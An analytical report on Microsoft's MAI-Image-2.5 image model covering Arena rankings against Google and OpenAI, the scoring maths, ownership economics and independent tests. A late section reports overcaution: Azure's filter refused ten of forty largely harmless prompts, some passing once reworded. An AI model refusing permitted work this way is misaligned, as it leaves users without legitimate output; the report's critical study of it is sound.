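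Thurrott attributed its claim to Kyle Daigle, the chief operating officer of GitHub, Microsoft's programming platform. (Elo is a rating method, not a benchmark.) The article quotes a sentence from Daigle that appears word for word in Microsoft's conference post, but that post names Nano Banana 2 and limits the win to editing. Suleyman's post is a closer match because it names Pro and specifies no task. The broad claim therefore probably came from Microsoft, but Thurrott itself recast the higher score as higher quality.

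The Decoder's June headline merged two leaderboards into one. A week earlier, the site had reported that Microsoft was only level with Nano Banana 2 at generation. The headline is right if "image generation" includes editing, as it often does, but it would mislead readers who take the phrase to mean making pictures from text.

Microsoft contributed to this confusion. Suleyman said on stage that the models were "number 2 on the leaderboards", but MAI-Image-2.5 was third on the one for generation. Microsoft was more careful in its model card, where it claimed a "top-3 ranking" on both. But in July, Microsoft AI's product page, *Discover and build with the latest MAI models*, advertised "best-in-class Arena ELO scores". That claim is hard to reconcile with second and third place unless the class excludes OpenAI's best model.

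Whether the broad version was true depends on which Google model it refers to. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft's MAI Playground*, independent trackers put both GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 ahead of MAI-Image-2.5 for generation. If so, Nano Banana Pro must have ranked below Microsoft's model, which fits the launch post. In that case, MAI-Image-2.5 beat Pro at both generation and editing but beat Nano Banana 2 only at editing. Thurrott's wording is therefore easier to defend than The Decoder's headline, even though it sounds just as sweeping.

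### The sceptics' case: level with Google, behind OpenAI

The sceptical view combines points that several outlets made separately. The strongest is OpenAI's lead. The Decoder had put Microsoft clearly behind OpenAI at image generation in May, and Ubergizmo noted in June that it also trailed at editing. Microsoft didn't dispute this, but it didn't draw attention to it. Suleyman never mentioned GPT-Image-2 in the keynote, and the text of the launch post doesn't name it.

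The age of the competing models also counts against Microsoft. Nano Banana 2 was three months old at the launch, and Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 were each about six months old. A new model that narrowly passes older ones may only have caught up with where its competitors were in the winter, and those companies probably had newer models on the way.

Office Watch made a similar point about features. It welcomed image editing with the word "finally", and said Google and OpenAI already had both editing and readable lettering. When MAI-Image-2 came out in March, Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI image generator aims for accuracy over hype* had likewise said that the company's in-house technology "remains behind its rivals". On this reading, Microsoft had closed most of the gap with Google by June but hadn't moved ahead.

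Some testers were disappointed too. The best-known verdict is PCMag's review of 6 June, "I Tested All 4 of Microsoft's New AI Models. Here's the Brutal Truth". According to the magazine's summary, which appears in Ground News' *I Tested All 4 of Microsoft's New AI Models* (2026), the reviewer was "not convinced they're ready for that spotlight". The review judged the four models together, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. Office Watch complained more specifically that anything longer than a very short prompt produced an error message on Microsoft's free test site. Only Flash was available there at the time, and the errors may reflect trouble with the site more than the quality of the model's pictures.

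At least one other tester disagreed. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft Build 2026 recap, from Windows to Copilot, all AI* judged MAI-Image-2.5 "on par with or in places ahead of Nano Banana Pro" and called it the most competitive release of the conference. The recap was less enthusiastic about Microsoft's reasoning model, which shows that a reviewer could be disappointed by the batch and still like the image model. Neither opinion comes from a controlled test, and neither affects the sceptics' main point about OpenAI.

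### The ownership case: good enough and in-house

Sean Endicott of Windows Central argued that Microsoft can reduce costs to developers because it now owns both the model and the cloud computers that run it. He expected the new models to put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and his argument doesn't depend on Microsoft ranking first.

Others put more weight on Microsoft's independence from OpenAI. The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* described Microsoft as the most prominent buyer of "someone else's intelligence" for most of the recent AI boom, and called its reliance on OpenAI a "structural dependency" that it had spent a year trying to reduce. Such a company is subject to its supplier's prices, release dates and priorities, and the supplier may also be a competitor. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*,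 compared the two companies to a married couple who had just rewritten their prenuptial agreement, leaving Microsoft free to compete directly. Constellation Research went further and wrote that Microsoft was "out of its OpenAI contract", but dismissed both that freedom and the benchmark comparisons as the "easy storyline". It considered Microsoft to be still catching up, but with the right approach.

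Microsoft held this view as well. In June, Suleyman wrote that the lab's work was "all about long term self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners". (In its conference post, Microsoft also argued that ownership now matters more than access to AI, but there it meant customers owning systems built on their own data and expertise.)

By July the emphasis had shifted further. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* called leaderboards "great for benchmarking" but said that "the proof lies in serving users in real product use cases". Its examples included Bing Image Creator, which by then ran entirely on in-house models by default, and PowerPoint, where MAI-Image-2.5 had cut the cost of computing chips by up to 84% compared with GPT-Image-2. At 84%, the money previously spent on chips for one picture would cover about six. A company that supplies pictures to millions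 of users might reasonably accept a slightly lower rank for that saving.

Microsoft said its models were beating competitors on quality, speed and efficiency in a growing number of its products, and it didn't concede that it had accepted lower quality. An outsider would argue that the models are "good enough", which is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on Microsoft's private comparisons.

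The argument combines three benefits that need separate evidence. The first is that Microsoft spends less on computing. It would get that saving from an efficient model built by another company too, although owning the model lets it decide what to optimise. The second is that developers pay less, but Microsoft could keep the savings, and Endicott wrote only that a more efficient model "can" reduce developers' costs. The third is that Microsoft needs OpenAI less, which requires its own model to replace OpenAI's in actual products. Office Watch found the new model listed in PowerPoint as one of several image options, which gives Microsoft a fallback but may not change much if most people choose another option.

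This argument still requires the in-house model to be good enough that people keep its pictures, though it doesn't need to rank first on Arena. If users disliked the pictures, Microsoft would have to go back to OpenAI or put up with a worse product.

### Where the views part

Almost everyone agreed that OpenAI was ahead in June and that Microsoft had improved quickly. The disagreements come down to five questions:

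1. Was the lead over Google real? Microsoft's case depends on a small difference in Arena scores, which could be partly chance. If it is, the sceptics are right that Microsoft only drew level. The ownership argument survives either way.

2. Does the model's quality show in use? People on Arena choose between two pictures, while someone working on a presentation needs one picture that is right, often after several changes. A model could do well at the first and be frustrating at the second, or refuse the request altogether.

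3. Does the price advantage hold? Microsoft compared list prices from May for one size of picture. Buyers need to know whether it is still cheaper for the edits they actually make, and whether the cheapest option is the model that earned the ranking or Flash.

4. Did the model reach users? This matters most to the ownership argument. An announcement that the model is "rolling out" is weak evidence. It would be more telling if Microsoft made it the default where OpenAI's models used to do the work.

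5. Did Microsoft's standing last? A lead over models from November and February could disappear with Google's next release. Microsoft also moved on quickly, and by August was promoting a successor in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*. For anyone choosing a model in June, the question is how long MAI-Image-2.5 itself stayed competitive. For those who stress ownership, it is whether Microsoft could keep replacing its models fast enough to stay close to Google and OpenAI.

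## Whether the Arena rankings put it ahead of Nano Banana

On launch day, MAI-Image-2.5 was slightly ahead of both Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro in Arena's rankings for editing pictures, but slightly behind Nano Banana 2 for making pictures from text. In each case, voters would be expected to prefer the higher-ranked model's picture about 52 times in 100.

### How votes become a score

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and vote between two models, whose names are hidden until after the vote. The site then picks a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings exclude votes people cast after seeing the names and votes from the part of the site where people choose which models to compare.

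*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the original site for text chatbots, argued that this method collects fresh prompts that reflect how people use AI. The method also brings in careless votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena removes duplicate votes, votes where a model revealed its identity, and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. Instead it gives every model a score and adjusts all the scores together until they match the voting results as closely as possible. This method is called the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two scores then predicts how often one model will beat the other:

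```
expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))
```

Here d is the model's score minus its opponent's. Two models with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means about 64 wins in 100, and a lead of 400 means about 91.

Arena can compare two models even if no voter has seen them side by side. If one model wins 60% of votes against a third model, the formula places it about 70 points above that opponent. If another model wins 58% against the same opponent, the formula places it about 56 points above. The first model is therefore about 14 points ahead of the second.

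Only differences between scores on the same leaderboard are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged. The editing and generation leaderboards have separate scales, so MAI-Image-2.5's scores of about 1400 for editing and 1250 for generation don't show that it is better at editing.

Before Bradley-Terry, Arena used the chess rating system, which changes a player's rating after every game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that the resulting ratings varied considerably. Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested several rating systems on chatbot votes, and Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. On the image leaderboards, some models have a few thousand votes and others have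 millions. Arena, then called LMArena, has since added a correction to its software for models with few votes. That should help, but the Michigan result is still a reason to be careful with small gaps between a new model and an old one.

### The editing scores of 2 June

Microsoft supported its claim about Google with a keynote footnote that listed Arena's editing scores for 2 June 2026 as 1403±9 for MAI-Image-2.5, 1389±4 for Nano Banana 2, and 1388±3 for Nano Banana Pro at its 2K resolution setting.

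The lead over Nano Banana 2 was 14 points, which the formula converts as follows:

```
1 / (1 + 10^(−14/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.923) = 0.52
```

MAI-Image-2.5 should win about 52 of every 100 votes against Nano Banana 2. Someone who tried both models on a handful of photographs would be very unlikely to notice a difference that small.

The footnote omits OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which Arena (2026) scored at 1467±5 on 22 May, far above every other model on the editing leaderboard. If that score still held on 2 June, GPT-Image-2 was 64 points ahead of MAI-Image-2.5 and would win about 59 of every 100 votes between the two. That lead would be more than four times MAI-Image-2.5's lead over Google's model.

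The numbers after the ± signs allow for luck in the voting. Arena calls them confidence intervals but doesn't give the confidence level in its explanation of the rankings. LMArena has published the software it says it uses for all its leaderboards, and the worked example calculates 95% intervals. If the leaderboards use the same setting, an interval calculated this way should contain the model's true score about 95 times in 100.

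If the two margins are also independent of each other, they combine like this:

```
margin on the gap = √(9² + 4²) ≈ 10
```

The true lead over Nano Banana 2 was probably between 4 and 24 points, which means between 51 and 53 wins in 100. That range depends on treating the errors in the two scores as independent, which is only an approximation because Arena calculates all the scores together. Zero is outside the range, so the lead was probably real, but it was small even at 24 points.

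Arena's own test is stricter. Arena works out the best and worst rank each model could have, given all the margins of error, and calls two models tied if these ranges overlap. MAI-Image-2.5's score could have been as low as 1394 and Nano Banana 2's as high as 1393, so their intervals were one point apart. But an older OpenAI model probably caused a tie anyway. It had scored 1392±4 on 22 May, so its score could have been as high as 1396. If that hadn't changed by launch day, MAI-Image-2.5 could have been third, behind both OpenAI models. Third was also the best possible rank for Nano Banana 2, so the two would be tied under Arena's rule.

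That is an odd way to compare two models, because the answer depends on a third. The range of 4 to 24 points is more informative. But the result was close enough that it could count as a tie under a reasonable rule, and Microsoft didn't mention this.

The lead also depended on when the scores were checked. traeai, a Chinese site that collects AI news, summarised a post by Arena that gave MAI-Image-2.5 a score of 1401 and a lead of 10 points over Nano Banana 2. Microsoft may have taken its figures at a different time, as scores change when new votes come in. With the same margins of error, a 10-point lead could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 20 points, so it is borderline whether Microsoft was ahead at all.

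### Text-to-image and the meaning of "No. 3"

Microsoft's third place for image generation dates from the May preview of MAI-Image-2.5. Arena gave the model a score of 1254 at the time, in a post that traeai reproduced. Only GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 ranked higher, according to TestingCatalog's *Microsoft readies new MAI voice and image models for Build 2026*.

On 3 June, Google's best model, Nano Banana 2, led MAI-Image-2.5 by 15 points, with a score of 1269±4 against 1254±7 (Arena, 2026). At that gap, Nano Banana 2 should win about 52 of every 100 votes between the two. Allowing for the margins of error, its lead was probably between 7 and 23 points. Arena's stricter test also put it ahead, with a possible rank of second or third, against fourth or fifth for MAI-Image-2.5.

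The Decoder was thus a little generous to Microsoft when it described the two models as level in May. That description is defensible if "level" means that most people couldn't tell the difference, but by that standard the models were level at editing too. Anyone who says that Microsoft passed Google at editing should also say that it was behind Nano Banana 2 at generation, because the evidence that it was behind is slightly stronger.

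Nano Banana Pro at its 2K setting was most likely Google's next model on the 3 June leaderboard, which scored 1245±4. MAI-Image-2.5 scored 9 points higher, but the ranges of possible ranks that Arena gave the two models overlapped. Microsoft said in its launch post that MAI-Image-2.5's scores "surpass" those of Pro. In the model card from the same day, it called the model "on par" with Pro, which describes the generation result more accurately.

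The table compares MAI-Image-2.5 with its three main competitors. The editing scores are from 2 June, except GPT-Image-2's, which is from 22 May. The generation scores are from 3 June. Arena listed those scores only by developer, so matching them to models relies on the order that TestingCatalog and Microsoft reported.

| Model | Editing score | Expected wins for MAI-Image-2.5 in 100 edits | Generation score | Expected wins for MAI-Image-2.5 in 100 generations |
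|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 1467±5 | 41 | 1384±6 | 32 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 1403±9 | – | 1254±7 | – |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1389±4 | 52 | 1269±4 | 48 |
| Nano Banana Pro 2K | 1388±3 | 52 | 1245±4 | 51 |

On 3 June, the day after the launch, Arena added Reve 2.0, from the image company Reve. It entered in second place with a score of 1280±11, which pushed MAI-Image-2.5 from third to fourth. MAI-Image-2.5 was still fourth on Arena's leaderboard of 5 June 2026, and the gap to Nano Banana 2 was 16 points.

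A rank also depends on what the ranking counts. When Microsoft advertised third place for MAI-Image-2 in March, it counted model families and laboratories instead of individual models, so several models from one competitor took up a single place. For example, on Arena's leaderboard of 9 April 2026 for photorealistic pictures, Microsoft's best model was fifth, behind three from Google and one from OpenAI, but Microsoft was third among laboratories.

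In its catalogue of AI projects, Microsoft also describes MAI-Image-2.5 as among the top three model families at both generation and editing. On launch day, it ranked third at generation and second at editing whether one counted models or laboratories, because no competing laboratory had more than one model ahead of it.

### A clearer lead over Microsoft's older models

MAI-Image-2.5's improvement over Microsoft's earlier models is much easier to establish than its lead over Google. The model card gives image-generation scores in seven categories. The last column here uses Arena's formula to estimate how often MAI-Image-2.5 would beat MAI-Image-2.

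| Category | MAI-Image-1 | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-2.5 | Expected wins over MAI-Image-2 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic and cinematic | 1104 | 1201 | 1247 | 57 |
| Product, branding and commercial | 1085 | 1191 | 1263 | 60 |
| 3D imaging and modelling | 1096 | 1184 | 1254 | 60 |
| Cartoon, anime and fantasy | 1100 | 1186 | 1268 | 62 |
| Art | 1104 | 1191 | 1256 | 59 |
| Portraits | 1095 | 1201 | 1261 | 59 |
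| Text rendering | 1069 | 1186 | 1278 | 63 |
| Overall | 1093 | 1190 | 1254 | 59 |

The overall gain of 64 points equals the lead GPT-Image-2 probably had over MAI-Image-2.5 at editing. The gain over MAI-Image-1 is 161 points, or about 72 wins in 100 comparisons.

Microsoft doesn't name Arena as the source of this table, but the overall scores for MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2.5 are identical to Arena's on 3 June. The score for MAI-Image-2 is 1190±8 in the card but was 1183±5 on Arena, probably because Microsoft reused an older figure from before more votes had brought the score down. This may explain why accounts of the improvement differ. Arena announced a gain of 72 points and Microsoft's project catalogue lists an average gain of 74.5, both larger than the overall gain in Microsoft's card.

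The card gives no margins for MAI-Image-2.5 and no scores for Google's models. In Arena's category leaderboards from 9 April, Google's best model scored 1292±8 for text rendering, according to Arena's text-rendering leaderboard (2026), and 1266±8 for photorealistic pictures, both higher than Microsoft's scores in the table. For portraits, Google's 1262±9 on Arena's portrait leaderboard (2026) was practically the same as Microsoft's 1261. Google's scores are about seven weeks older than Microsoft's, and GPT-Image-2 joined the leaderboards in between, so the comparison is only rough. But it gives no sign that MAI-Image-2.5 had overtaken Google in text rendering, where it had improved most.

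### The chart of twelve kinds of edit

For editing, Microsoft's launch post has a chart instead of a table of scores. The chart divides MAI-Image-2.5's Arena matches into twelve categories of edit and shows the share the model won, tied and lost in each. Microsoft sorted the categories by the share won minus the share lost, starting with the strongest.

The matches took place on 31 May and 1 June against all the models then active on Arena. The chart is a poor guide to the contest with Google because a tall bar for wins may mostly reflect easy opponents. Many of the models on the editing leaderboard were old or weak, and MAI-Image-2.5 should win about 76 votes in 100 against one that scored 1200.

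Microsoft included only categories with at least 100 judged matches. This excludes the least reliable results, but 100 matches is still a small sample. If a model wins 55 of 100, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model could easily be no better than its opponents. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split would take about 2,400 matches.

Microsoft also left out matches in which the voter rated both pictures poor. This is reasonable for deciding which model is better, since a joint failure favours neither, but it means the win rate doesn't show how often edits work. If two models both failed at the same 40 of 100 edits and MAI-Image-2.5 won 36 of the other 60, the chart would show a 60% win rate for a kind of edit that goes wrong at least 40% of the time.

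Outsiders could not check the categories against a public leaderboard, because Arena did not divide its editing results into categories until 30 July, nearly two months later. It then used the same seven categories it already had for image generation.

### What a vote can't show

An Arena vote records which of two pictures somebody preferred. For generation, that is close to what most users want to know. For editing, voters should also check whether the model left everything else alone, but nothing forces them to. Suppose two models are asked to make a bicycle blue, and one changes only the bicycle while the other also makes the light in the scene warmer. Some voters will choose the warmer picture, though a person restoring a family photograph might prefer the model that changes only what was requested.

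The score also combines many kinds of request, so a model that is excellent at replacing objects and bad at changing lettering can have the same score as one that is decent at both. The Bradley-Terry model is based on the assumption that a single number describes each image model well enough, so the 52% prediction is an average over the requests Arena's visitors made. Someone who only edits product labels could get very different results with either company's model.

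Arena votes don't record how many attempts it took to get a usable picture or what the picture cost. But voters see real outputs for their own requests, which is more than most company demonstrations offer, so it's fair to treat the rankings as good evidence about first impressions.

The margins of error don't account for any of these problems. More votes narrow the margins, but if voters consistently favour warm light over accuracy, extra votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

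### Testing before release

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns private testing of models before release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this practice had distorted Arena's leaderboard for text chatbots, because a few large companies could enter many unreleased versions under codenames and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release. It also argued that the same companies received more of the voting data, which could help them train models to suit Arena's voters.

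Arena disputed some of the paper's figures and said its testing policy was public and open to all developers, so it wasn't unfair if some companies chose to run more tests than others. In its FAQ, Arena still defends the practice, arguing that AI companies test many versions privately anyway and that on Arena the public can influence which ones go forward. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories, among other customers, so it has a financial reason to keep those laboratories happy.

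The reply answers the complaint about fairness better than the one about accuracy. Even if every company can test as many versions as it likes, the best score tends to be a lucky one. If a company tests five equally good versions, each with a margin of ±9 like the one for MAI-Image-2.5, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. With ten versions, the error rises to about 7 points, half of Microsoft's lead over Nano Banana 2.

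Arena's main safeguard is to collect new votes after release. In September 2025 it began labeling scores "preliminary" for models that companies had tested anonymously, until enough new votes came in. These votes gradually correct a score that started too high by luck, because the company can't choose which ones count.

The paper was about chatbots, but the problem can affect image models too. Arena allows private tests of both, and Nano Banana got its name from one. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 shows how much an early image score can change, whatever the reason. In April it led in image generation by 242 points, which would mean 80 wins in 100 comparisons. On 5 May Arena updated the score to reflect votes from its "full user base", and by 3 June the lead over Nano Banana 2 was 115 points, or 66 wins in 100. OpenAI was still comfortably first, but a much smaller correction could erase a 14-point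 lead.

MAI-Image-2.5's editing score was open to the same doubt. Arena added the model to its editing leaderboard on 2 June, but voters had already judged its edits on 31 May and 1 June. The score that Microsoft cited on launch day must therefore have come largely or entirely from votes cast before release. It was probably based on only about 5,000 votes, judging by other models with similar margins, while Google's leading models each had well over 100,000. Microsoft hasn't said how many versions it tested, so we can't calculate how much of the score was luck. There is no evidence that it tested an unusual number.

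Later votes suggest luck played only a small part. On Arena's editing leaderboard of 16 November 2026, MAI-Image-2.5 scored 1400, 3 points lower than at launch. Nano Banana 2 had dropped out of the top fifteen, where the lowest score was 1391, so MAI-Image-2.5 still led it by at least 9 points.

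## What it can do in use, and what it refuses

Winning Arena votes doesn't guarantee that a model's pictures are usable, and in everyday work the model also has to accept the request. For such work, Microsoft advertised local edits, legible text, consistent faces, and added objects that fit the scene's light and perspective. Independent testers have mostly tried generation rather than editing. In the largest of their tests, the content filter on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, blocked a quarter of the requests.

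### Who tested it, and how

The largest test comes from Nate's Image Model Arena, one tester's comparison of image models, separate from the Arena voting site. Nate sent 40 prompts to MAI-Image-2.5 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Twenty-two of the prompts asked for scenes of nineteen-year-olds or forty-year-olds in eleven historical periods. The others covered fashion, product photographs, pets, food and imaginary worlds. Nate judged the pictures by eye, published a written verdict instead of scores, and called the model "a hard do-not-use".

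Office Watch's *PowerPoint AI Images Tested* tried one prompt, for a street protest with three signs, on each image model in PowerPoint's menu. Microsoft's model, Flash, returned service errors on every attempt. CIAOPS's *New Microsoft image model* (2026) is one of a series of blog posts that run the same prompt on each new model and show the pictures without scoring them. It tested MAI-Image-2.5 and Flash on 4 June.

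So most of the detailed evidence comes from one person, and none of the three testers tried editing.

### Local edits

In its simplest demonstration, Microsoft starts with a beige tote bag in front of a green brick wall and asks the model to make the bag orange. The bag turns orange, but in its written descriptions Microsoft calls the wall green before the edit and teal after it. The edit may have changed the wall's colour too, or Microsoft may have described the same colour in two ways. In another demonstration, a person carries the orange bag and Microsoft asks for peonies "peeking out" of it. This time Microsoft describes the wall as green both before and after the edit.

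Scenario's help page *MAI Image 2.5* gives a harder example. The user asks for a winter version of an athletic advertisement, with frost in place of violet smoke, a new headline and a navy background, while the athlete's pose and outfit stay the same. This is closer to real design work than recolouring a bag, but Scenario offers the model to its own customers, so it isn't an independent tester.

Better evidence comes from OneDrive, where people edit their own photos. In July, Microsoft AI reported that "save rates" had risen by 26% since MAI-Image-2.5 took over key editing tasks there. A save rate is presumably the share of edits that people keep, which is a more direct sign of usefulness than a vote between two pictures. Microsoft didn't give the starting rate, so a 26% rise could mean going from 20% to about 25%, or from 60% to about 76%. The time within which 95% of requests finish also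 fell by about a quarter, so some of the extra saves may come from fewer people giving up while they wait.

### Text in pictures

Microsoft demonstrates lettering with a tub of "Vanilla Watermelon New Zealand Ice Cream". It asks the model to change the text to "LICORICE and AUCKLAND…", and the new label has both words, correctly spelled. The tub also changes from green to blue and the background from blue to red. The published instruction ends in an ellipsis, so the missing part may have included the new colours.

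The volume in the small print is 570 mL before and after the edit, but 470 mL in a gallery picture of what looks like the same tub. Both numbers are close to a pint, since an imperial pint is 568 mL and a US pint is 473 mL. The brand name is "DARCY'S" before the edit and "D'ARCY'S" after it. These differences may be errors in Microsoft's descriptions, but a food company would have to check such details before printing a label. In the launch post, Microsoft warned that the model can produce "plausible but inaccurate" details.

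Office Watch's protest signs would have been a good independent test because they had unusual wording, such as "Land Rights for Gay Whales". Two OpenAI models and Flux.2 Flex, from the German company Black Forest Labs, got all three signs right, but Flash produced nothing to judge. Office Watch still wrote that Flash drops details from dense text and occasionally gives people an extra finger. It included no picture of either fault, and neither remark is about the full MAI-Image-2.5.

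### Faces

The demonstrations on the product page barely test Microsoft's claim that a face stays recognisable after an edit, even from a new viewpoint. One edit adds flowers to a bag, which doesn't require the model to show the bag's owner from a new angle. The most detailed portrait, of a young woman blowing soap bubbles on a rooftop, started from a written description, so there is no original face to compare it with.

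Nate's test doesn't help either. The historical scenes deliberately show different people at nineteen and at forty, and Azure refused the one prompt about keeping a character the same, which asked for a duck modelling a series of products. This claim has the least evidence of the four. Judging it also takes someone who knows the person pictured, because a stranger may accept a slightly altered face that a friend or relative would notice immediately.

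### Light, perspective and how things fit together

To add peonies to a tote bag, the model has to place the stems behind the front edge of the bag and light the flowers to match the rest of the image. In Microsoft's example, the flowers peek out of the bag, so the model appears to have placed the stems correctly. Microsoft says it paid special attention to shadows and other complex lighting when it chose training images.

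Nate's Image Model Arena found problems with the logic of whole scenes. In pictures set in 1980 and 2000, the computer faced away from the people using it. In a 2025 scene, people held a phone and a pet in ways that made no physical sense. A 1960s beach bonfire had strange coloured framing, an abstract structure had parts that didn't connect to their supports, and a popsicle looked bizarrely over-sharpened. Six of the thirty pictures that Azure let through were therefore faulty, and there may have been more, since Nate presented these as examples.

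These faults count against Microsoft's claim that the model understands scene structure, but they may be less common in editing because the source image already has the structure right. In a photograph of an office, for example, the computer already faces the right way, and the model only has to keep it that way.

### How it compared with Nano Banana 2 on paper

| | MAI-Image-2.5 at launch | Nano Banana 2 |
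|---|---|---|
| Maximum resolution | About 1 megapixel | 4K, about 16 megapixels |
| Pictures a user can supply | 1, for editing | Up to 14 |
| Web grounding | None in the developer settings | Google Search and Image Search |
| Speed | No time per picture given | "Gemini Flash speed", with no time given |

The figures for MAI-Image-2.5 come from Microsoft's developer documentation. Those for Google's model come from Google's *Nano Banana image generation* and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*. The description of its speed comes from Schmid's *Developer Guide* (2026).

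Resolution matters most in print. At 300 dots per inch, a common print standard, a picture 1024 pixels wide covers about 3.4 inches, while one 4096 pixels wide covers more than 13. Microsoft's limit is usually enough for a small illustration on a web page.

The fourteen pictures that Nano Banana 2 accepts can include up to ten objects and four people whose appearance should stay the same. A furniture shop could send photos of a sofa, a lamp and a rug and ask for all three in one room. With MAI-Image-2.5, the shop would first have to paste the photos into a single picture.

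Web grounding lets the model look things up before it draws. One of Google's examples uses image search to find accurate pictures of a quetzal, a Central American bird, and another puts the current weather into a miniature London. A developer using MAI-Image-2.5 could look up the weather separately and add it to the prompt. Doing the same for an unfamiliar bird is harder, because a description rarely captures everything a photograph would show.

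Google's model was clearly ahead on three of the four measures, and there isn't enough published information to judge the fourth. The single-picture editing ranking that Microsoft advertised included none of these measures. Google had declared Nano Banana 2 ready for general use on 28 May, according to Google Cloud, while Microsoft launched its model as a preview. Both companies have since released newer versions, including Google's Nano Banana 2.1.

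### Ten refusals in forty requests

Azure blocked ten of Nate's prompts as content safety violations. Nate's Image Model Arena then tried rewording them:

| Refused prompt | Result of rewording |
|---|---|
| 1950s sock hop (a school dance) | Accepted on the first attempt |
| 1980s roller disco | Accepted on the first attempt |
| 1950s pin-up centrefold | Accepted on the second attempt, as a "tasteful vintage fashion magazine page" |
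| Editorial fashion portrait | Accepted only with a mannequin instead of a person |
| Couture portrait | Accepted only with a mannequin instead of a person |
| Neon glamour portrait | Still refused |
| Old Hollywood portrait | Still refused |
| Duck modelling products | Still refused |
| Two advertisements with a person eating a burger | Both still refused |

Of the refused prompts, only the centrefold gave a cautious filter an obvious reason to block it. The sock hop and roller disco scenes passed when described in plain, comma-separated phrases, so the wording, not the subject, probably triggered the refusals. The filter may have misclassified the nineteen-year-olds in those scenes as children, but Azure gave no explanation. The reason for blocking the duck prompt is also unclear.

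The refusal rate depended heavily on the subject, so the overall figure of one in four isn't a good estimate for other users. Azure refused all five fashion portraits but only two of the 22 historical scenes. A clothing shop might run into the filter constantly, while someone making slide backgrounds might never notice it. Nate also used the model through OpenRouter, whereas Microsoft says companies that use Foundry directly can adjust the filters on their own copy of a model.

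The other tests neither confirm nor contradict these results. Office Watch also got errors, but attributed them to a lack of server capacity at Microsoft, not a safety filter. CIAOPS tried only one prompt, which isn't enough to show a pattern.

Google's customers have similar complaints. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user objected that the filter blocked lingerie, bikinis and sleepwear, all of which clothing shops need to photograph. These requests are closer than a roller disco to what a sexual-content filter is meant to catch, but the commercial problem is the same.

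### Where a request can fail

As a first layer of protection, Microsoft filtered the training data with safety classifiers, programs that recognise sensitive material. This gives the model fewer examples of prohibited subjects to learn from, so it should be worse at drawing them even if a request gets past the later layers.

The next two layers are filters around the finished model. One checks the prompt before the model starts work, and the other checks the picture before the user sees it. A harmless prompt can still fail at the second check if the picture turns out more revealing or violent than the user intended. Ganguly notes in *Build a Production Editing Recipe with MAI-Image-2.5* that Microsoft keeps filtering and abuse monitoring on for early customers during the private preview.

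Azure's policy then determines how strict the filters are. Microsoft sorts harmful content into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rates its severity as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft, text models by default block content rated medium or high, while image models also block content rated low. A text model could therefore answer a mildly suggestive request that an image model would refuse.

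That strict default would explain many of Nate's refusals, especially the glamour portraits, but Microsoft hasn't published the exact settings for MAI-Image-2.5. Microsoft lists extra checks for OpenAI's image models on Azure, covering public figures, deceptive pictures of political candidates, studio characters and profanity, but it doesn't say whether they apply to its own model.

Each added filter also brings its own mistakes. Suppose the prompt filter and the output filter each wrongly stop 5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated:

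```
share wrongly refused = 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975
```

Nearly 10% of harmless requests would then fail, though each filter alone looks fairly accurate.

### Safety tests without results

Before the launch, Microsoft's red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to make MAI-Image-2.5 produce harmful pictures. Microsoft says in the model card that the teams used methods ranging from straightforward prompts to advanced attacks, with help from experts on particular kinds of harm. They tested the model before and after Microsoft added protections. They reported the weaknesses they found to the developers, who tried to fix them. The red teams then attacked the updated model.

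This is a sensible procedure, but Microsoft doesn't publish figures for the results. Customers can't tell how many attacks worked at the start, how many still worked at the end, or which kinds of harm were hardest to prevent. Microsoft also doesn't report how often the protected model refused harmless requests, which matters because a filter can block many attacks simply by refusing too much.

According to Microsoft's transcript of the keynote, Suleyman said, "We've reduced over-refusals". He was referring to all seven models in the family and gave no figures, so it isn't clear how much MAI-Image-2.5 improved, if at all. Nate's results don't disprove the statement, because a model that refuses ten of forty harmless prompts could still be better than one that refused fifteen. Running the same forty prompts on MAI-Image-2 would be a simple check. The refusals were still enough to put Nate off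 using MAI-Image-2.5 for commercial work.

### Cleaner edits and better fakes

Ubergizmo reported a concern among unnamed technical analysts that edits without visible flaws make deepfakes harder to identify. The reasoning is sound. People often spot a fake by a warped hand or a shadow that points the wrong way, and a good local edit has fewer such mistakes. Most of the picture also remains true to a real photograph, so checking the location or the weather may not expose the fake. (Finding the original photograph still would.)

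Microsoft forbids using the model to deceive people or impersonate real individuals, but the four filter categories (hate, sex, violence and self-harm) aren't designed to detect deception. The system could refuse a burger advertisement but allow a forged photograph of an official opening a ballot box, unless Microsoft also checks for political deception.

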